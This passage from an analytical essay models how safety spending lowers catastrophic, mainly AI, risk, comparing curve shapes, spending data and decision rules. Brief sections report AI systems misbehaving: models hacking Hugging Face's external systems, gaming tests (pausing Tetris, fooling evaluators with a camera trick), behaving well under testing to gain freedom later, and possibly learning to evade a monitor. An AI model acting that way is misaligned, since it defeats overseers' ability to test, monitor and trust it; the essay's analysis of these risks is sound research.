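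With a plain exponential, an analyst can avoid the problem by treating the published estimate as the starting point and counting only spending beyond what forecasters expected, because the rest of an exponential curve is another exponential with the same k. This doesn't work for a curve with a floor. Suppose the true baseline is 10 percent, half of it removable, and forecasters expect safety work to remove half of the removable part. They will report 7.5 percent, of which only a third is still removable. If the analyst still assumes that half is removable (φ = 0.5), the model will overstate the most that additional spending can remove, giving 3.75 percentage points instead of 2.5.

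### Spending that follows the danger

As the security data showed, effective work can look harmful when spending responds to the danger. For example, suppose each unit of safety work halves the yearly hazard. In the first year, the unprotected hazard is 0.2 percent, and society buys one unit, which lowers it to 0.1 percent. Ten years later, more powerful technology has raised the unprotected hazard to 0.8 percent, and an alarmed society buys two units, which lower it to 0.2 percent. Spending and risk have both doubled, so safety work appears to cause danger in a simple comparison, even though the later hazard would have been four times as high without it.

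OpenAI similarly paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a startup, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Someone who compares safety effort with incidents month by month could find the greatest effort just after the worst incident.

Comparing developers with one another can produce the opposite error, making safety spending seem more effective than it is. Shulman and Thornley note that, other things being equal, the developer who most underestimates the dangers of an AI system is the most likely to deploy it. That developer will probably also spend little on safety, so some of the harm caused by its poor judgement would look like the result of its small safety budget.

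The usual remedy is to find a change in spending that had nothing to do with the danger, such as a cut made because a donor went bankrupt. Gandal and colleagues used government guidance as a similar source of variation to study cyberattacks, but their data also covered hundreds of firms that had been attacked and hundreds that had not. For catastrophes, researchers would have no such outcomes to compare, even if spending changed at random.

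### What present budgets contain

Estimating the effectiveness of safety spending requires knowing how much safety work is already under way. Published figures measure different things, and none covers everything that lowers the risk.

In September 2026, Anthropic released an unusually direct measurement of how much of its computing power for AI research and development goes to safety. The share was about 6 percent during one week in July, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It was about 12 percent for the part of that research driven by AI systems. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Gan adds that the 6 percent figure relies on best-effort labels.

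It is also unclear what "safety" covers. Ghaffary gives the same range of 6 to 12 percent but describes the work as "safety monitoring". Monitoring protects a company only while the monitoring continues, so if the figure mixes it with research, the figure does not fit a model where all safety computing builds lasting knowledge.

Gan's baseline gives safety research 5 percent of a laboratory's total computing power, whereas Anthropic's measured 6 percent is a share of research computing only. The baseline also gives capability research 50 percent of the total, so safety receives about 9 percent of research computing. Anthropic's share is about a third lower than that, and would be only 3.3 percent of total computing if Anthropic divided its computing between research and customers as the baseline does.

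Converting the share into money also requires assuming how much of Anthropic's computing spending goes to research. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. If between half and three quarters of this went to research, a 6 percent share would have been about $170 million to $250 million that quarter, excluding salaries. The research group Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, but it could not separate staff costs from other expenses and did not separate safety from other research.

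A constant share for safety can hide rapid growth in safety spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If safety received 5 percent of this spending in both years, its budget would rise from about $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion.

Headcounts cover more organisations. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The totals depend on which teams inside AI companies count as safety teams. They also exclude AI agents, so they are becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal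 platform in August 2026.

Publications provide another measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify research titles as safety, capabilities or other, and estimates how each company's safety share has changed over time. The sample is 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. According to the article, DeepMind should not be compared with the other two, because adding a paper to an index is different from featuring a post on a company's website. A company may also publish more of its safety research than of its commercially valuable work, which would make its safety share look too high.

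All of these measures leave out the cost of caution, such as the revenue a company loses when it delays a release for safety reasons.

Errors in measured spending carry over directly into the effectiveness parameter. Suppose experts agree that a company's present safety work lowers its risk by 10 percent. An analyst who believes this work used 12 percent of research computing will calculate half the effectiveness per unit of computing as one who believes it used 6 percent.

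### Judgement in place of data

Without outcomes to count, researchers rely on expert judgement, but their risk surveys rarely cover how spending would change the risk. Shulman and Thornley collect several examples. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction before 2100. In a later survey of machine learning researchers, the median probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 percent. Neither result includes an estimate of the risk under a larger safety budget.

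The answers can also depend on how the question is worded. Shulman and Thornley note that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly reworded questions. If rewording changes an estimate by more than a safety programme would, we cannot measure the programme's effect by comparing estimates from different surveys.

Judging how risk would respond to a budget that nobody has ever spent is considerably harder than judging an AI system that already exists, and even existing systems now require expert judgment. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy tests were by then too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR,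 a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One changed answer shifts the result of such a survey by six percentage points.

A few people have estimated the risk under different amounts of effort. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75 percent under Plan E, which has almost no dedicated safety effort, and 7 percent under Plan A, which has strong support for safety. Moving from Plan E to Plan A reduces the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.07, a cut of about 95 percent, or a little over four halvings.

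This is closer to what a calibration needs than a single risk estimate, but it still gives no value for α. Greenblatt's plans differ in political and institutional support, which has no obvious price, and spending a billion dollars would not necessarily move the world from one plan to the next. The plans may also become possible under different circumstances. For example, a frightening accident could persuade governments to adopt Plan A while also revealing that AI is more dangerous than people thought. The risk under Plan A could then differ from what it would be if someone brought the plan about without such an accident.

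A better survey would ask each expert for the risk at several levels of spending. Suppose an expert answers 10 percent with no spending, 7.5 percent with $100 billion and 6.25 percent with $200 billion. The second fall is half the first, so on Jones's curve the floor is 5 percent. These three answers determine the baseline, φ and α, and a fourth answer would test whether the curve has the right shape.

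The calculated floor would be very sensitive to rounding. It falls to 3.75 percent if the expert says 6 percent instead of 6.25, and rises to 5.8 percent if the expert says 6.5. Few people can distinguish a 6 percent risk from a 6.5 percent one.

### One assumed point on the curve

Many cost-benefit studies avoid choosing a curve by assuming how much a single budget would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley do this for a $400 billion package, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner used to defend diminishing returns. The curves in the table all start at a risk of 1.85 percent for the decade and fall to 1.75 percent when spending is $400 billion. This drop of 0.1 percentage points is the smallest that Shulman and Thornley expect.

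| Curve | Risk after $800 billion | Risk after $4 trillion | Risk with unlimited spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.66% | 1.06% | 0% |
| Shifted power law with a = 1 | 1.66% | 1.18% | 0% |
| Exponential, with a tenth of the risk removable | 1.70% | 1.67% | 1.67% |

One point on the curve can be enough to decide whether to buy one package. Shulman and Thornley assume that a global catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of people. With about 340 million Americans and a value of $10 million per life, the $400 billion package pays for itself if it lowers the risk by a little over 0.02 percentage points, about a fifth of what they assume. Their conclusion can therefore hold even if they greatly overestimate the reduction in risk. But one point isn't enough to decide whether to buy a second package, since a second $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.09 points on the first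 two curves and by only 0.05 on the third.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie similarly assume in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) that spending $250 billion over a century would lower the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent of its value. On an exponential curve, halving that risk would cost about $17 trillion, whereas Shulman and Thornley's figure implies about $5 trillion to halve the combined risk they consider. The two assumptions don't contradict each other because they concern different dangers and periods. Both are judgements about what a budget could achieve, and neither is based on an observed fall in catastrophic risk.

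Funders' thresholds set the most a funder should pay for a given reduction in risk, so they can't be used to estimate how much risk a given amount of spending would remove. At $10 million per life, for example, an American agency should be willing to pay up to $340 billion to lower every American's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, which would save about 34,000 lives on average. Spending $340 billion could reduce the risk by more or less than this.

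Philanthropists who fund work on existential risk sometimes use thresholds of the same kind, stated in dollars per 0.01 percentage points of risk. If a funder's threshold is $1 billion for that reduction, a $50 million grant qualifies only if the funder expects it to lower the risk by at least 0.0005 percentage points. An analyst who takes this minimum as the grant's actual effect is reasoning circularly. Tightening the threshold to $500 million would double the effect credited to every grant that still qualified, even though the projects had not changed.

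### Test scores as stand-ins

Researchers can measure how scores on safety tests respond to effort. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem and shared their findings in a common forum (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). After a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing, the agents had closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

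This final score alone does not determine how quickly returns diminished. The agents would have passed 23 percent after about 60 hours if their progress was exponential, or after about 7 hours if it was hyperbolic. Experimenters can easily distinguish the two by recording the score every hour, repeating the project with different budgets and assigning those budgets at random. For test scores, they can solve most of the problems that make catastrophic risk hard to study.

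Modellers still need to know how the test score relates to catastrophe. The elasticity of risk with respect to spending is the percentage improvement in the score from one percent more spending, multiplied by the percentage fall in risk from a one percent improvement in the score. An experiment can measure the first number, but modellers have to use judgement to estimate the second. Suppose a test covers a failure that accounts for a tenth of the hazard, and that closing some share of the gap on the test prevents the same share of real failures of that kind. Closing 97 percent of the gap would then cut the hazard by 9.7 percent. If the failure accounts for only a hundredth of the hazard, closing the same share of the gap would cut the hazard by about 1 percent.

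Trying to raise a safety score can also make it a worse measure of safety. Growiec and Prettner cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. Shulman and Thornley give examples from AI. One system paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another used a camera trick to make human evaluators believe a robot hand was completing its task. Agents that search for ways to raise a safety score may likewise find flaws in the test. A capable system might also behave well during testing because it expects to gain more freedom later, in which case its score would be highest when it was most dangerous.

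Gan says that testing his model would require measuring how fast particular safety work lowers the assessed hazard. He defines safety knowledge by how much it reduces the hazard rather than by publications or results on evaluation tasks. But someone has to assess the hazard, so this measurement would also depend on judgement.

Companies can also count misbehaviour during ordinary use. Business Today reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. A monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000, and human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week. These events are frequent enough to show a trend within weeks.

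If the monitor blocks fewer decisions, the agents may have become safer, or they may have become better at avoiding the monitor. Testers can partly separate these explanations by adding harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. If the catch rate stays high while blocked decisions become rarer, the agents are probably causing fewer problems of the kinds tested. The catch rate does not apply to kinds of misbehaviour the testers did not think of.

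## How much the choice of form changes the answer, and how to decide without settling it

Suppose a risk is 10 percent with no safety spending and 8 percent after one unit of spending. Funders often know little more than this about a real risk. At least three curves fit both figures: an exponential, a shifted power law, and an exponential with a floor at 5 percent.

| Curve | Formula | Risk after 10 units | Marginal return at 0 units (points per unit) | At 1 unit | At 10 units |
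|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.10·0.8^x | 1.1% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| Shifted power law | 0.10·(1 + x)^(−0.322) | 4.6% | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| Exponential with a floor | 0.05 + 0.05·0.6^x | 5.0% | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.015 |

After one unit of spending, the marginal returns under the different forms differ by less than 40 percent. After ten units, the power law and the curve with a floor still give similar risks, but another unit removes nine times as much risk under the power law. An expert could therefore estimate the risk at ten units to within half a percentage point and still misjudge the value of the next unit by a factor of nine.

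The best budget depends on the marginal return. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as one unit of safety spending, spending should stop once another unit would reduce the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. The table gives the stopping point for that case and for catastrophes that cost a tenth as much and ten times as much.

| Curve | Best budget if the catastrophe costs 100 units | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
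|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.6 | 13.9 | 24.2 |
| Shifted power law | 1.4 | 12.8 | 77.9 |
| Exponential with a floor | 1.8 | 6.3 | 10.9 |

At stakes of 1,000 units, the exponential and the power law give almost the same best budget, although the remaining risk is 0.4 percent under the exponential and 4.3 percent under the power law. The budgets match only by coincidence, since the power law's best budget is three times the exponential's at stakes of 10,000 units and less than half of it at stakes of 100. A funder therefore can't be cautious by always assuming the same form.

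### When the best budget is zero

If a curve is vertical at zero, some spending is always worthwhile. All three curves in the example have finite slopes at zero, so each has a level of stakes below which spending should not start. If the catastrophe would cost 35 units, each unit spent has to reduce the risk by at least 2.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, and only the power law is steep enough for that.

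A third of Jones's simulation runs therefore give zero spending partly because he chose an exponential. A pure power law would have given positive spending in every run, whatever the parameters. On Trammell and Aschenbrenner's modified curve, which is vertical at zero sacrifice, giving up the first 1 percent of consumption cuts the hazard by 7 percent instead of 2 percent.

Whether a curve is vertical at zero spending sometimes hardly matters. The curve 0.10·0.8^(√x) is vertical there, and like the three original curves it puts the risk at 10 percent with no spending and 8 percent with one unit. If a catastrophe would cost 20 units, the best amount to spend is zero on the original curves and only 0.045 units on this one.

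The difference is larger in Jones's baseline. With the cost counted in all ten years, the best budget is zero, because the first dollar returns only about 40 cents. Under a shifted power law with b equal to a tenth of a year's GDP and an exponent of 0.29, spending a year's GDP also removes half of the removable risk, but the first dollar returns about $1.70, so the best budget is about half a percent of GDP a year.

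Since b stands for the protection that exists before any deliberate spending, a small b describes a danger that almost nobody has worked on. Evidence about whether cheap, untried precautions exist would help more in deciding whether to start spending than a better estimate of what spending a year's GDP could achieve.

### Conclusions that survive a change of form

In the example, a society that already spends one unit should spend more under all three curves. With 1,000 units at stake, another unit is worth spending if it reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, and it reduces it by at least 1.3 under every curve. Whether present spending is too low depends on the slope at the present budget, so the shape of the curve far beyond that point doesn't matter.

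The slope has to come from evidence, because the two risk levels do not determine it. A curve with a floor at 7.99 percent also passes through 10 and 8 percent, but its marginal return after one unit is only 0.05 percentage points. If the curve may be S-shaped, only a high slope settles the question.

The choice of form changes the best total budget, as the stopping points show, and also the best division between causes. Suppose a funder has 60 units to divide between two separate dangers, and each risk is 10 percent at zero spending and 8 percent after one unit. The first risk follows the exponential. To minimise the sum of the two risks, the funder should give the second danger 30 units if its risk also follows the exponential, 40 if it follows the power law, and 18 if it follows the curve with a floor.

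Gan asks whether a laboratory should take extra computing for safety from its customers or from capability research. He compares the two sources by how much each reduces the hazard per unit of service customers lose. The answer depends on the share of computing customers could use once development is complete. If that share is above 63.5 percent, customers would lose a lot from delay, so the extra computing should come from them. Below 63.5 percent, some should also come from capability research.

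The threshold barely changes with assumptions about the danger. When Gan varies how the hazard splits between its two sources, how late it arrives, and how far a pause lowers it, the threshold stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent. Moving the full-speed probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to anything between 5 and 90 percent doesn't change the threshold at all, because that scales the hazard removed by both sources equally.

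The form of the benefit curve matters much more. Gan values customer services by the square root of their quantity. With the fourth root, the threshold is 240 percent, which no share can reach, so capability research should always contribute. With an exponent of three quarters, the threshold is 43 percent, which is less than the 45 percent that customers use at full speed. Customers should then provide all the extra computing, even if they could never use more than they do now.

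### Results that need no particular form

Some conclusions follow from general properties of the hazard function. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider every function that meets a short list of conditions:

- The hazard falls to zero if society gives up all consumption.
- Returns to giving up consumption never increase.
- In percentage terms, the hazard responds at least as strongly to the share of consumption society keeps as to the level of technology.

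They also keep γ above 1, so that extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer.

The first two conditions imply that giving up 1 percent of consumption removes at least 1 percent of the hazard. Now suppose a planner has already found the best level of sacrifice. Giving up another 1 percent must then cost at least as much as it is worth. With C for consumption, its cost in utility is 1 percent of C^(1−γ). Its benefit is at least 1 percent of the hazard multiplied by v, the value of civilisation's future. Therefore,

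hazard ≤ C^(1−γ)/v.

Because v never falls in this model, the upper limit on the hazard shrinks as consumption grows. With γ at 1.5, the limit halves each time consumption quadruples. If consumption grows without limit, the hazard falls to zero, whichever function is correct.

When γ is 1.5, the cumulative hazard stays finite if consumption grows faster than t^k for some k > 2, where t is time. Any steady exponential growth meets this condition.

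The argument does not show whether a planner would let consumption grow that fast, which depends on the functional form. If the hazard is proportional to consumption, all the conditions on the list hold, but the planner keeps consumption below some limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. The general result therefore does not establish that civilisation can survive.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also test a hazard function built from redundant safeguards. Each unit of consumption carries some risk, and each additional unit of safety goods per unit of consumption multiplies that risk by the same factor below one. In their notation, the hazard is

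δ = A·x·e^(−b(1−x)/x),

where x is again the share of consumption that society keeps and b measures how effective the safeguards are. As in their main model, the planner gives up nothing at first, and the hazard eventually falls exponentially, so survival is possible. The speeds differ, though. With their simulation's values for growth and γ, the hazard falls by 1 percent a year in the long run instead of 0.4 percent, and consumption growth approaches 2 percent a year instead of 0.8.

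The same appendix extends the finding about faster growth to every hazard function on the list. If survival is possible under the best policy, faster progress along the same technological path makes survival more likely, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. This result does not cover danger that comes from the speed of change.

These results exclude any floor under the hazard that technology or policy could have caused. They also describe an ideal planner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth could increase the risk if policy is bad enough.

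### Averaging over forms

A funder who can assign a probability to each curve should average the risks at every level of spending, then apply the usual stopping rule to the average. If the three curves in the example are equally likely and the stakes are 1,000 units, the best budget is 11.4 units. The average curve has a floor of 1.7 percent, a third of the 5 percent floor on one of the three curves.

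At high stakes, even an unlikely curve can determine the budget if it flattens slowly. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100,000 units, and the funder gives the power law a probability of one in ten and divides the rest equally between the other two curves. The best budget is then 78 units, compared with 35 for a funder who was sure of the exponential. The extra spending is worthwhile only if the power law is true, but at these stakes a one in ten chance of that is enough to justify it.

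Jones instead first finds the best spending for each draw of the parameters and then averages the results, so every draw counts equally. But choosing the wrong amount does more harm in draws where the danger is large, and a society that must choose before it knows the parameters should take that into account.

Averaging the risk first also changes the form of Jones's curve, as it does for any exponential with an uncertain effectiveness parameter. Jones draws ξ almost uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average is the hyperbolic curve with K equal to one year's GDP. If society minimises the average loss and Jones's treatment of costs stays the same, the best spending is about 10.6 percent of GDP a year, compared with his average of 8.1 percent.

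Neither Jones nor Gan assigns probabilities to different forms, so the weights would have to come from judgement about the safety work itself. For example, someone who thinks a problem may have no solution should give substantial weight to curves with a floor.

### Planning for the worst curve

Lashkari asks whether society in Jones's framework should be averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. He writes down a rule in which society considers a set of possible risk functions and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad, but he does not calculate an answer.

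In the three-curve example, the total loss is the spending plus the average loss from catastrophe. At stakes of 1,000 units, a budget of 6.9 units gives the smallest worst-case loss. Beyond that, the curve with a floor gives the largest loss, and more spending only adds to it because money has stopped reducing the risk. Planning for the worst case therefore leads to much less spending than averaging over the curves does.

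The rule's answer also depends on which curves are in the set. If the set includes a flat curve, on which the risk stays at 10 percent whatever anyone spends, that curve gives the largest loss at every budget. Spending only increases that loss, so the best worst-case choice is to spend nothing. Jones's range for φ starts at zero, so it includes this flat curve.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies worst-case planning to a government's promised limits on risk and delay, which have to hold at the lowest productivity of safety research that the government can't rule out. This caution increases customers' losses. In the paper, they give up 13 percent of the value of five years of services if productivity may be as low as the plan can tolerate. If the government knows that productivity equals the fitted value, a plan of the same kind can reduce that loss to as little as 4.1 percent.

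### Choosing the smallest maximum regret

Regret is the difference between the loss from a chosen budget and the loss from the best budget for the true curve. A funder can calculate each budget's regret on every curve and choose the budget whose largest regret is smallest. This doesn't require assigning probabilities to the curves. Because it compares each budget with the best one for the same curve, a curve on which every budget leads to a large loss has less influence on the choice.

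The table applies the three rules to the example, again with stakes of 1,000 units. The last column adds the flat curve. The averaging rule gives every curve in the set equal probability.

| Rule | Best budget | Largest regret on the three curves (units) | Best budget with the flat curve added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the curves | 11.4 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Plan for the worst curve | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0 |
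| Minimise the largest regret | 10.2 | 2.1 | 7.6 |

With a budget of 10.2 units, the funder loses at most 2.1 units by not knowing which curve is true. Allowing for the flat curve reduces that budget by about a quarter, but not to zero, because spending nothing would be a much larger mistake if the exponential curve were true.

Gan uses this rule for a regulator who must fix a laboratory's computing shares before knowing how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, how well its knowledge transfers to stronger systems, whether the amount of safety computing matters as well as its share, whether safety work speeds up capability, and whether the danger continues after development ends. Regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than it would be under the constant shares a fully informed regulator would choose.

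In the ten cases where safety work doesn't speed up capability, the regulator's regret is at most 0.15 percentage points with the main budget and 0.28 with any budget Gan tried. In these cases, the cost of a rule to customers is known in advance, and the ranking of the rules within budget hardly changes between cases. Changing other parameters, such as halving the length of the takeoff period, never raises the regret above 1.13 points.

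If safety work speeds up capability, the largest regret rises to 5.9 points when customers can use all the computing that becomes free at the end. Development then runs faster and customers lose less than the regulator expected, and an informed regulator would have used the difference for more safety research. Finding out in advance whether this spillover exists would eliminate the 5.9 points of regret, but finding out only whether safety research is unproductive would not change it.

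This is good evidence that a fixed rule can work well when the parameters are uncertain, but weaker evidence that it can when the functional forms are uncertain. Gan keeps the square-root returns to safety computing and the underlying hazard functions the same in all 13 cases. He also compares only constant shares on a grid, so a more flexible rule could do better than his informed regulator. A rule with low regret can still leave a high risk. In the case that combines weak research, fading knowledge and spillover, the chosen rule leaves a 98 percent chance of catastrophe.

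### Spending in stages

A society could also start with a modest budget, learn about the curve, and then decide whether to continue. In the example, the first 6.3 units are worth buying on all three curves, so the society needs more information only to decide whether to spend beyond that.

If the three curves are equally likely, the average regret of the 11.4-unit budget is 1.4 units, so a funder should pay no more than that to learn which curve is true. At stakes of 10,000 units, knowing the curve would be worth about 19 units.

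After a second unit of spending, the risk would be 6.4 percent on the exponential, 6.8 percent on the curve with a floor and 7.0 percent on the power law. For a frequent kind of failure, a company with thousands of incidents could tell these apart. For a catastrophe, distinguishing 6.4 from 7.0 percent reasonably reliably would take about 10,000 independent periods, with more than 600 catastrophes among them. A permanent catastrophe would end the experiment, so the only evidence available is from substitutes such as near misses and test results.

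Waiting for this evidence also exposes people to more risk in the meantime. Suppose the figures in the example are risks per decade, each decade's safety must be paid for separately, and the stakes are 1,000 units. A society that spends one unit in the first decade, instead of 11.4, faces an 8 percent risk instead of an average of 3.4 percent. This adds 46 units of expected loss and saves only 10.4 units of spending. Even perfect knowledge of the curve, worth 1.4 units in each later decade, would take about 250 years to make up the difference.

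Learning first is more attractive when most of the danger lies ahead, as at the start of Gan's scenario. The plan in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that begins with safety research alone is meant to build up protection, but its first months could also show how productive the research is. At the fitted productivity, the cheapest plan needs only 7.5 months of research before development restarts. Stopping then, rather than after a full year, would require outside assessors who could measure how far the hazard had fallen.

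Society can also introduce the dangerous technology in stages. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), who show that delaying adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports a related result by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in which a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. A society that adopts the technology slowly has limited exposure while it learns, unlike one that adopts it fully and starts with a small safety budget.
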